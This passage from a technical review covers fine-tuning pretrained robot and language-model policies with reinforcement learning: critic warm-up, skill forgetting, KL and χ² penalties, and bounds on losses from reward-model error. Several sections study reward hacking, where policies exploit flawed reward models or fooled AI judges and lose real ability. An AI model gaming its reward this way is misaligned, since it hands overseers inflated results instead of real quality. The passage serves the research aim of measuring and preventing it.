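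On HalfCheetah with a near-optimal start, the exploration policy never controlled more than about 100 of the 1,000 steps. With a mediocre start, it gained control quickly. The weak point is step 3, because the safety check is another learned value estimate. If that estimate is too high for states the robot has rarely visited, the algorithm will hand over control too early.

### A cloned policy has no critic

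Behaviour cloning trains only a policy, so a developer has to add a critic to use one of these algorithms. A randomly initialised critic rates actions arbitrarily at first, and the early updates shift the policy toward the actions it rates highly. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* that this quickly degrades a competent policy.

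PORL trains the critic before the policy changes. The frozen policy acts in the environment, taking a random action in about one step in ten, and the new critic learns from the results. SAC starts updating the policy only after this warm-up. Without the warm-up, the policy failed completely on difficult tasks. With 5,000 warm-up steps it did better, but still not as well as it could.

PORL was also tested on cloned policies for three manipulation tasks that rewarded only success. Performance still dropped at the start, then recovered and finished above the level of the cloned policies. The warm-up can't remove the dip entirely, because the critic has learned the values of the old policy and the policy starts changing as soon as SAC takes over. Updating the critic 16 times per step instead of 4 made the dip smaller.

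A poor critic may do less lasting harm than a pessimistic one. On HalfCheetah, Xiao and colleagues started with a policy that had a normalised score of 48 and paired it with critics from several sources. One critic, taken from an early stage of an unrelated SAC run when that run's policy scored only 12, caused an initial drop. But the policy soon recovered and overtook the one trained with a conservative critic fitted to recorded data. After 500,000 steps, the conservative critic still undervalued actions outside the recordings, which made the policy less likely to take them. The comparison used a single dataset, so it may not apply to other tasks.

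The same problem occurs in large robot models. In *FORCE*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned VLAs in three stages. They first trained a conservative critic on demonstrations. Next, they let the policy make a few attempts and trained the critic on both these and the demonstrations, so that the critic covered the states this policy reaches, including its failures. Finally, they fine-tuned the policy online, raising the probability only of demonstrated actions and actions with above-average estimated value.

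Without the middle stage, success fell as soon as online training began. The table gives the number of steps the policy needed to reach 80% success in simulation.

| Task | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking a cube | 28,000 | 18,000 |
| Picking up a cube | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Pushing a cube | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Placing a sphere | 30,000 | 20,000 |

The uncalibrated policy reached 80% on all four tasks, so its early fall was temporary, and calibration reduced the number of steps needed by about a third. On a real robot arm, average success over six tasks rose from 48% before online practice to 98% afterwards, compared with 45% for cloning. Zhang and colleagues removed calibration only in simulation, so it is unclear how much of the real arm's improvement depended on it.

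### Skills that the policy stops practising

A policy can also lose a skill because it no longer encounters situations that require it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides the states of a task into those close to the start of an episode and those far from it. The policy must pass through the close states to reach the far ones, so early in fine-tuning almost all its experience comes from the close states. Updates that improve its behaviour there also change the parameters that control its behaviour further on. By the time it reaches the far states, it may have lost the skills it needs there.

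Even a good clone can have this problem, because small errors accumulate. If a policy goes irrecoverably wrong on one step in a thousand, it will reach a state 2,000 steps away in only 14% of episodes. Wołczyk and colleagues studied such a case in NetHack, a game set in a dungeon with many levels. Their starting policy learned by cloning 115 billion moves of AutoAscend, a program with hand-written rules. The clone scored just over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, while AutoAscend regularly went deeper. The researchers fine-tuned the clone with a version of PPO, using the game score as the reward.

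A second experiment used a simulated arm that had to complete four jobs in one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg, and push an object around a wall. The starting policy could do the last two jobs but not the first two. Because the first two came first in the episode, the policy could not practise the last two during fine-tuning until it had mastered the others.

The researchers compared plain fine-tuning with several ways of retaining skills. In replay by cloning, the policy also trains to match the starting policy's actions on a stored set of states. Kickstarting does the same on the states the current policy visits. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old behaviour.

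| Experiment | Start | Plain fine-tuning | Best retention method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Just over 5,000 points | Fell and did not recover | Over 10,000 points, with kickstarting |
| Four robot jobs | Could do the last two | Similar to training from scratch | All four in 80% of episodes, with replay |

In NetHack, plain fine-tuning caused a lasting drop in the score it was meant to raise. In the robot experiment, the policy first lost its old skills and then slowly regained them. After 100,000 steps, its success rate at pushing an object around a wall had fallen to zero. It later relearned the task in a different way, and its pretraining saved it no time. With replay, the policy completed all four tasks 80% of the time, or about 95% per task if they were equally difficult.

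The right method depends on which states the starting policy handles well. Kickstarting was best in NetHack, where the starting policy was reasonable everywhere. It failed completely with the robot, because it made the new policy imitate the starting policy even on the two jobs the starting policy could not do. Replay avoided this by using only states from the jobs the starting policy could do. EWC was better than plain fine-tuning in every experiment but never the best method, and in NetHack its performance eventually declined.

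Short-term rewards can also cause a policy to abandon a useful skill. Parts of the NetHack dungeon have box-pushing puzzles that bring no immediate points but give access to valuable equipment. Without a retention method, the policy stopped solving them and pursued quicker rewards. Kickstarting also had trouble preserving this skill, because the puzzles come late in the game and were missing from early experience. Replay used AutoAscend's games, which include the puzzles.

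Retention is a drawback when the starting policy is bad, because it preserves the bad behaviour. A developer therefore has to know roughly where the starting policy is worth keeping.

### Copying its own behaviour

Replay requires the old data, which a developer may have had to delete for privacy, licensing or storage reasons. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) shows that applying the cloning loss instead to whatever the policy does during fine-tuning can destroy the starting policy.

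In the IFQL method, a cloned policy proposes 32 or 64 actions and a critic picks the one with the highest estimated value. During fine-tuning, the critic learns from new experience. If cloning also continues, the policy learns to copy the actions the robot has just taken. These are fewer and more alike than the demonstrated actions, so the policy's next proposals are less varied, and so is the data the robot then collects. Eventually the data has too little variety for the critic to learn to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

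The researchers fine-tuned for a million steps, stopping the cloning at different points, with three runs per setting. The table gives the final success rates.

| Cloning stopped after | Arranging two cubes | Ant robot playing football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 85% | 71% |
| 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

Freezing the proposals from the start worked best on both tasks. With so few runs, the order of the middle rows is uncertain. In a related method, FQL, continued cloning ended at 0% on both tasks, while freezing ended at 98% and 30%. The loss had lasted to the end of a million steps. Neither changing the weight of the cloning term by a factor of ten in either direction nor resetting the optimiser prevented it.

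The results explain a puzzle in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, where a cloning term removed the initial dip but could limit the final score. When they cloned only the latest 20,000 steps, the policy improved faster at first but later crashed. A cloning term preserves good behaviour only while its data contain that behaviour. iRe-VLA also trained on its own successes, but it kept the original demonstrations in its training data.

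Freezing isn't enough for every kind of policy. When Islam and colleagues replaced the proposing policy with a Gaussian one, which can represent only one cluster of actions per state, fine-tuning failed even without further cloning. The critic had too few distinct actions to choose from.

### Starts too narrow to improve

A cloned policy may lack useful actions before fine-tuning begins. Suppose that in some state the demonstrator takes a useful action 5% of the time, and the data contain ten visits to that state. The action has a 60% chance of never appearing in the data. If it doesn't appear, a clone that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The clone then never tries the action, so fine-tuning on the clone's own attempts cannot reinforce it.

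Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that, on some tasks, a clone trained on too few demonstrations has at least an even chance of giving zero probability to an action it needs to match the demonstrator. It will then never try that action, however many attempts it makes. The proof covers policies stored as tables. A neural network seldom gives an action exactly zero probability, but an action it takes once in a million attempts is just as hard to discover in practice.

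Their remedy, PostBC, widens the policy where the demonstrations leave doubt. If the data contain n visits to a state with A possible actions, and the demonstrator took action a in k of them, the estimated probability becomes

(k + 1)/(n + A).

If a state has four possible actions and the demonstrations visit it ten times, an action that never appeared gets a probability of 7%. This falls to 0.1% after 1,000 visits, because the action's absence is then good evidence that the demonstrator avoids it. PostBC mixes a small share of this estimate into the ordinary cloned policy. For robots with continuous movements, it adds noise to the demonstrated actions, with more noise in states where predictors trained on different samples of the demonstrations disagree.

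The researchers compared PostBC with plain cloning and with cloning that adds the same amount of noise everywhere. They let each policy make 2,000 attempts at a task and trained a critic on the successes and failures. The policy then proposed several actions at each step and the robot took the one with the highest estimated value. Each cell gives the success rate in percent before and after adding the critic.

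| Tasks | Plain cloning | Uniform noise | PostBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 71.0 → 68.1 | 68.0 → 76.1 | 69.7 → 81.3 |
| Moving a can | 43.1 → 76.9 | 42.3 → 82.4 | 44.7 → 84.5 |
| Fitting a nut | 17.9 → 54.4 | 17.8 → 54.2 | 18.1 → 56.8 |
| 16 kitchen tasks | 22.2 → 36.3 | 20.9 → 47.6 | 23.5 → 63.4 |

A narrow starting policy usually led to a smaller gain rather than a loss, except in cube lifting. There, with a critic trained on 1,000 attempts, the cloned policy's success rate fell from 71.0% to 59.4%, with a margin of about ±4.5 points. With 2,000 attempts, it was back within the margin of its starting level. The proposing policy's parameters never changed in this experiment, so errors in the critic must have caused the drop.

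Another result on the same task also implicates the critic. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a critic on PostBC's attempts, then used it to choose among the plain clone's actions. The clone then succeeded 29.4% of the time, less than half its success rate without the critic. They conclude that PostBC's advantage comes from offering more actions to choose from. The size of the drop also suggests that a critic fitted to one policy's behaviour can do harm when it guides another.

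### Language models and abilities outside the reward

For a language model, the far states are prompts that fine-tuning leaves out. A reward can be correct for customers' requests and still not preserve the model's skill at translation or reading comprehension. InstructGPT's scores fell on several benchmarks of these skills, including SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a given passage. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, such questions made up about 3% of the customer prompts in its comparison data, while open-ended writing made up 46%. Labellers still preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

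OpenAI's remedy resembles replay in robots. It adds a third term to the penalised objective:

E[r̂ − β·log(π/π_ref)] + γ·E_pretrain[log π(x)].

The last expectation is over ordinary text x from pretraining, so each update also raises the probability of that text. The weight γ is unrelated to the discount in the value function. At γ = 0 the method is plain PPO, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. The extra term needs no labels and doesn't require the developers to know which abilities are at risk, but it protects only the abilities that the pretraining text exercises.

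Some of InstructGPT's losses may have come from the supervised stage rather than the feedback, and more recent evidence makes this plausible. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on new tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use), using either further supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task.

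As the reinforcement-learning models improved on the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised models' scores fell much more, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks. The same contrast appeared when OpenVLA was trained to pick up a can and then tested on whether it could still open and close drawers.

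Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the policy. Suppose a model sees a picture of a 4 and has to name any even digit. It starts with a probability of 0.70 for 4, 0.01 for 0, 0.09 for the other even digits combined and 0.20 for the odd digits combined. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and strengthens the correct ones. If it reaches perfect accuracy while keeping the correct answers in their original proportions, the probability of 4 rises to 0.875 and the KL divergence from the start is −log 0.80, or 0.22. Supervised training on examples that answer 0 for every even digit also reaches perfect accuracy, but its divergence is −log 0.01, or 4.6.

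In a small experiment of this kind, the divergence on the new task, averaged over the starting model's answers (the reverse of the usual KL penalty), predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. For the language models, the R² was 0.71. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and supervised training on a reinforcement-learning model's outputs did about as well as that model. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on which answers the policy learns, and training on its own answers is one way to find solutions close to the starting model.

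Training a model on its own responses does not guarantee that it keeps its skills. Lanchantin and colleagues' model lost 12 points in mathematics when it trained only on chat, although it drew new pairs from its own responses at every step. Its feedback came from a learned reward, which may have pulled it far from its starting point. Guo and colleagues' PPO-Replay is harder to reconcile with the OpenVLA result, because it also learned from its own attempts with a correct reward and still lost skills. It trained on five tasks in turn instead of one, and it used a critic, which GRPO does not have. Training the same model with both algorithms on the same sequence of tasks could show whether the critic or the number of tasks was responsible.

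## What does staying close to the reference policy buy, and when does it fail?

A developer who doubts the feedback can raise the KL weight β to keep the fine-tuned policy closer to its starting point. This doesn't always prevent a decline, since some near-optimal robot policies got worse even under PROTO's KL penalty. But a short calculation bounds the loss from reward errors if the optimiser works and the errors are not too extreme.

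### A floor under the loss

The proxy reward is r̂ = r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the reward model's error. K is the KL divergence of the optimal penalised policy from the starting policy, which is also the reference policy.

1. The starting policy pays no penalty, and the optimal policy scores at least as high on the penalised objective after paying βK. Its average proxy reward must therefore be at least βK higher.
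2. A rise in proxy reward is a rise in true reward plus a rise in average error. So the true reward improves by at least βK minus the growth in error.
3. If the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the starting policy, its average grows by at most σ√(2K).
4. The true reward therefore changes by at least βK − σ√(2K). This expression is lowest at K = σ²/(2β²), where it equals −σ²/(2β).

The policy can end at most σ²/(2β) below its start.

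Sub-Gaussian means that, under the starting policy, the average of exp(λ(e − ē)) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, where ē is the average error. A normal distribution meets this condition with σ equal to its standard deviation. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, obtains the limit in step 3 from a standard inequality, which holds for any function f:

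E_π[f] ≤ K + log E_ref[exp(f)].

Setting f = λ(e − ē) and dividing by λ shows that the error grows by at most K/λ + λσ²/2. This bound holds for every positive λ and is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

Suppose σ is 0.5, on the scale where a lead of one unit wins 73% of comparisons. The greatest possible loss is 0.125 at β = 1, 0.25 at β = 0.5 and 2.5 at β = 0.05. Halving β doubles this loss, and halving σ cuts it to a quarter. At β = 0.5, the greatest loss occurs at a divergence of 0.5, and an optimal policy with a divergence above 2 must have improved. This is because an optimal policy moves far only if the proxy reward rises enough to offset the divergence penalty, and sub-Gaussian errors alone cannot raise it that much.

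The floor is reasonably tight. If all the scores are normally distributed, the largest possible loss is σ²/(4β), half of what the floor allows. It occurs when the proxy is the true reward with its sign reversed.

Capping the policy's KL divergence from the reference, K, limits how much the true reward can fall, however bad the reward model is. If the true reward is a success rate between 0 and 1, an inequality that Mroueh uses limits its change to √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 can therefore lower the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, and one of 0.5 by at most 50. At a divergence of 2 the limit reaches 100 points, so it gives no protection from there on. The two successful summarisers that Stiennon and colleagues trained were well past that point, with divergences of 14 and 18.

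### What the floor takes for granted

Although the calculation assumes exact optimisation, the floor holds for any policy that scores at least as high as the starting policy on the penalised objective. A developer can check this by measuring the proxy reward and the divergence. If the policy scores lower than the starting policy, the floor drops by the difference. A bad critic can cause such a shortfall even when the reward is correct.

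The error must also have light tails, which is harder to check. In the earlier example with three responses, the reward model overrates C by 2 units and the starting policy produces C 1% of the time. The error's standard deviation is only 0.20, but the smallest σ that meets the sub-Gaussian condition is 0.65. At β = 0.25, the floor therefore allows a loss of 0.85. The actual loss was 0.31, and the largest possible loss from the starting policy was only 0.79.

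The gap is wider when errors are rarer. Suppose one response in a million gets a proxy score 10 units too high, and all the others are scored correctly. The standard deviation of the error is then 0.01, while σ is 1.9. A check of 10,000 sampled responses would miss the faulty one 99% of the time. Suppose also that the other responses all have the same true reward, and the faulty one's is 2.5 units lower. Fine-tuning at β = 0.5 then raises the faulty response's probability to 77% and lowers the average true reward by 1.9 units.

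Finally, the true reward of a response must not depend on which policy produced it. This condition can fail if users grow tired of a style once every answer has it. Retraining the reward model during the run also changes its error, so each stretch of training needs its own σ. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots.

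### When extreme errors are too common

No σ exists when the error e is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of e exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The average of exp(λe) is then infinite for every positive λ, so the floor no longer holds.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can then permit an unlimited proxy gain with almost no divergence from the reference policy. Their construction takes all responses with a proxy reward above a threshold t, raises their combined probability to 1/t, and scales down the rest evenly. As t grows, the divergence shrinks but the gain doesn't, because the gain is roughly the new probability times the reward.

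The table shows this calculation for a proxy reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The average proxy reward rises by about 1.5 in every row.

| Threshold t | Probability at the start | Probability afterwards | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.01% | 0.002 |

If the proxy reward had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would need a divergence of at least 1.1. Raising the probability to 10/t would make the gain ten times as large, and the divergence would still go to zero.

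If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, changing 0.1% of the responses moves its average by at most 0.001. These policies have therefore lost almost nothing. The danger is that the proxy reward and the divergence both look excellent even though the policy has not improved.

Training may not find such a policy. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the policy that training produces depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence from the reference policy grow together, in which case their calculation doesn't limit how much worse the policy can get. Bounding the reward removes the problem but can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent rewarded on clipped profits would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

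One study tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored about 1.9 above the chat model's average, but it was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 and raise its average reward by only 0.02. The tests measured the rewards rather than the errors in them, and no search can cover more than 10^2000 possible strings.

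Light tails do not guarantee improvement. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as β falls if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound. Measured curves turn down instead, which they attribute to dependence between the two. In one of their examples, the true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet very high proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors. However strict the selection, the average true reward never rises above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because a higher true reward within that range still helps a response pass the threshold.)

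### Charging for the ratio instead of its logarithm

A KL penalty is weak against rare errors because it charges for the logarithm of the probability ratio. Raising a response from one in a million to 1% costs only about 0.08. The χ² divergence,

χ² = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²],

charges for the ratio itself. Half of it, the version that Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use as a penalty, comes to about 50 for the same change.

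They favour this divergence because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. If the error has standard deviation s under the starting policy, its average grows by at most s√χ² under the new one. Repeating the earlier steps with a penalty of β·χ²/2 gives a floor of s²/(2β). This is the earlier formula with σ replaced by an ordinary standard deviation, so the errors can have heavy tails as long as s is finite. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, the largest possible loss falls from 0.85 to 0.08.

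The optimal policy also has a different form. As long as no probability would become negative, it satisfies

π/π_ref = 1 + (r̂ − average r̂ at the start)/β.

A response's probability therefore grows in proportion to 1/β, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. The table compares the two penalties on the three-response example, where the starting policy has a true reward of 0.794.

| β | C's probability, KL | True reward, KL | C's probability, χ² | True reward, χ² |
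|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.796 | 3% | 0.854 |
| 0.25 | 48% | 0.489 | 6% | 0.914 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 12% | 0.882 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.000 | 22% | 0.784 |

The same β doesn't make the KL and χ² penalties equally strong, so it is fairer to compare policies with similar proxy rewards. The χ² policy with a proxy reward of 1.03 has a true reward of 0.914, while the KL policy at β = 0.4 has a proxy reward of 1.06 and a true reward of 0.758. The χ² penalty also fails eventually, and at β = 0.05 its policy is slightly worse than at the start.

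Multiplying the formula for the optimal policy by the true reward and averaging shows that the average true reward changes by exactly the starting covariance of r and r̂, divided by β. Under a KL penalty, a positive starting covariance guarantees only an early gain, but here the gain lasts until some response's probability reaches zero. This limits how far the policy can move. If the worst response scores 3 units below average, β must be at least 3, so a response 3 units above average can at most double in probability.

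Huang and colleagues turned the χ² penalty into an algorithm, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. They replaced log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). They kept the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can set probabilities to zero, which breaks the derivation that DPO relies on.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a χ² penalty with a prompt that has four possible answers. A safe answer has a starting probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and only one of them is good, with a reward of 1. The remaining probability goes to an answer with a reward of 0. The comparisons may well include neither rare answer, which leaves the reward model with no data on which one is good. If it rates the bad one as good, then with n = 100 and β = 0.1 the KL policy gives that answer 60% of the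 time, and its true reward falls from 0.255 to 0.20. A policy with the χ² penalty gives the bad answer 3% of the time and has a true reward of 0.48. The KL policy would reach 0.42 with β = 0.2, so a well-chosen KL weight recovers much of the difference here. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no KL weight works well.

The guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the policy one hopes to match, and doesn't require them to cover every possible policy. But its constant grows as exp(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. For R = 3, that factor is about 400.

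### Staying close in actions or in outcomes

Laidlaw and colleagues use the same divergence to find a guaranteed improvement. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy. Measured in standard deviations under that policy,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

The proof splits the standardised proxy into ρ times the standardised true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. Moving to the new policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). For the χ² policy at β = 0.25 in the example, ρ is 0.60 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.067, while the actual gain was 0.120. A developer who knew ρ could check the bound without measuring the new policy's true reward, although estimating ρ requires measuring some true rewards under the starting policy.

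In this bound, χ² compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. The usual penalty compares only their actions in the same state. The two comparisons are equivalent for a language model that writes one reply, but they can differ greatly for a controller that takes many steps. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy's actions, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

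Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in the five environments where training without a penalty had made the policy worse. Each cell shows the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight.

| Environment | Starting policy | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
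| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

A KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse everywhere, but it brought no clear improvement on the pandemic and insulin tasks. On insulin, including states in the penalty made more difference than changing from KL to χ², which hardly mattered. For the language model, χ² beat KL by 0.13, less than the spread of 0.27 between the KL runs. The researchers chose each penalty weight by the true reward of the resulting policy, which a developer usually can't do. Penalising states is also harder because it requires training a second network to distinguish the two policies' experience.

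### A preference that omits the task

A reward model can predict preferences accurately and still omit most of what the designers want. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) took diffusion policies that already did their tasks well and fine-tuned them to also respect a new preference. For each preference, a person compared 1,024 pairs of states. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels, then trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty.

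In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the new preference was to keep the pusher out of one corner. In the stacking task, the two preferences were to centre the upper block on the lower one and to align their edges.

| Preference | Success before | Success after | Effect on the preferred feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, avoid a corner | 98% | 90% | Avoided the corner in 0% of runs before, 100% after |
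| Stacking, centre the blocks | 88% | 92% | Final offset fell from 3.9 to 0.9 cm |
| Stacking, align the blocks | 88% | 96% | Final misalignment fell from 33° to 21° |

(The paper describes the Push-T percentages as runs that entered the corner, but the result makes sense only if they are runs that avoided it.)

All the success rates are even numbers, which suggests that each comes from 50 trials. The margins of error would then be ±9 to 12 points, so none of the three changes in success is certain.

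The KL weight had a clearer effect in Push-T. Success dropped markedly with a small weight, while a large one left the policy hardly changed and still taking its old route. The learned reward covered only the pusher's position, so only the KL penalty preserved the skill of moving the block. In terms of the floor, the whole pushing task was part of the error e.

Stacking was different because a centred, well-aligned block is also less likely to fall. The preference reward therefore roughly matched the goal of the task, and moving somewhat away from the starting policy could improve both the reward and task success. Chen and colleagues found no simple relation between the KL weight and success in stacking. A suitable weight thus depends on what the reward leaves out, as well as on how many labels are wrong.

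### Is the penalty just early stopping?

The floor limits how bad the final policy can be, but it doesn't guarantee that a penalised run finds a better policy than an unpenalised run stopped at the same distance from the reference. Gao and colleagues compared PPO runs with different KL weights, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable advantage in the gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run would have.

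If this holds generally, a developer who can measure true quality during training could drop the penalty and keep the best checkpoint. Without such measurements, a penalty still sets a stopping point, but that point depends on β and may be far from where true quality peaks. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits each update, so even their unpenalised runs were somewhat restrained.

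Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report results that don't fit the early-stopping account. Their algorithm, a variant of GRPO, has no such built-in limit. In a chat experiment, they stopped every run according to its win rate on the training prompts, and the KL penalty still helped. With the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model won 27.6% of comparisons, up from 21.7% without it, and the 3-billion-parameter model won 52.8%, up from 44.2%.

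They also tested reference resets, which replace the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory this only weakens the penalty. The first optimum is proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂/β), and using it as the next reference gives an optimum proportional to π_ref·exp(2r̂/β). After i rounds, the result equals that of a single run with a KL weight of β/i, and the largest possible loss grows to i·σ²/(2β).

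The experiments went better than that. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large reward model as the true judge. The table gives win rates against reference summaries.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
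| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models. For Pythia 1B, none of the fixed KL weights tested reached the same true reward as resets did, so the course of training must matter as well as the optimum. When a run continued after its reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's new responses. However, resets need many more training steps, and another model judged the results.

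The researchers attribute the gain to the shape of the reward, arguing that reward hacking often exploits a sharp peak, where a small change in the policy would lose much of the proxy reward. Gradient regularisation avoids such peaks by penalising the squared length of the reward gradient. The algorithm, which uses no KL penalty, estimates the effect of the gradient penalty by computing the gradient, shifting the parameters slightly along it and computing the gradient again.

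They compared the methods on GSM8K, with rewards from either an answer checker or a small language model. The language model was given the correct answer but was still easy to fool. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Reward and model | Start | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
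| Answer checker, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| AI judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| AI judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the AI judge and no penalty, the larger model lost almost all its ability. With the KL penalty it instead gained 18 points, and with gradient regularisation it gained 30. The 1.5B results come from single runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

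Gradient regularisation has no equivalent of the σ²/(2β) floor. Its theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly between similar responses. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the method could favour a wrong answer on a broad, flat peak. A consistent preference for long answers might produce such a peak, since slightly longer or shorter responses would all score well.

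### The same weight protects good and bad habits

In the GSM8K experiment, the KL penalty helped the smaller model when the AI judge supplied the reward but lowered its score by 8 points when the answer checker did. The penalty depends on how probable a response was under the starting policy, regardless of whether it was right, so it restrains improvements as well as harmful changes.

If the penalty weight β is low enough for accurate rewards to correct an error the starting policy almost always makes, it is also low enough for equally large reward errors to replace an answer the policy almost always gets right. Suppose the starting policy answers wrongly 99% of the time, and the reward model scores the right answer one unit higher. Fine-tuning raises the right answer's probability from 1% to only 7% at β = 0.5, but to 60% at β = 0.2. If the policy instead starts out right 99% of the time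 and the reward model scores the wrong answer one unit higher, fine-tuning at β = 0.2 lowers the right answer's probability to 40%.

The same conflict appeared when Ye and colleagues varied β with accurate and flawed judges, and in BRIDGE when a tight confidence set excluded the best policies.

Scoring a few responses with the true reward can help set the weight on the proxy reward, which corresponds to 1/β. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) draw several responses to each of a small set of prompts from the reference policy and score them with the true reward. They then adjust the weight until the reweighted responses have the highest average true reward. The weight can go to zero, which leaves the proxy unused, or become negative if the proxy ranks responses backwards. The method can also weaken the reference policy's preferences by raising its probabilities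 to a power below one. For example, a power of one half reduces 99-to-1 odds between two responses to about 10 to 1, before the reward has any effect.

But all the calibration responses come from the reference policy, so the weight is reliable only for errors that appear in those responses. An error that occurs in one response in a million will almost certainly be missing from the sample.

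## Can one guarantee a policy no worse than the start, and when should the start be kept?

A guarantee is possible, but only under strong assumptions or after enough direct testing, and a strict test often rejects policies that were better. A KL penalty limits the loss that reward errors can cause but doesn't rule it out. Several other methods treat the starting policy's performance as a minimum and depart from that policy only where the data justify the change. Their formal guarantees mostly fail for long robot tasks and free text. A simpler option for a developer who can safely run both policies is to switch only if the new one is clearly better.

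### Keep the old policy unless a test clears the new one

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed a procedure for settings where even trying a bad policy is too costly. It uses only trajectories recorded under the old policy:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
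3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average return.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound reaches a floor set by the user. Otherwise report "no solution found" and keep the old policy.

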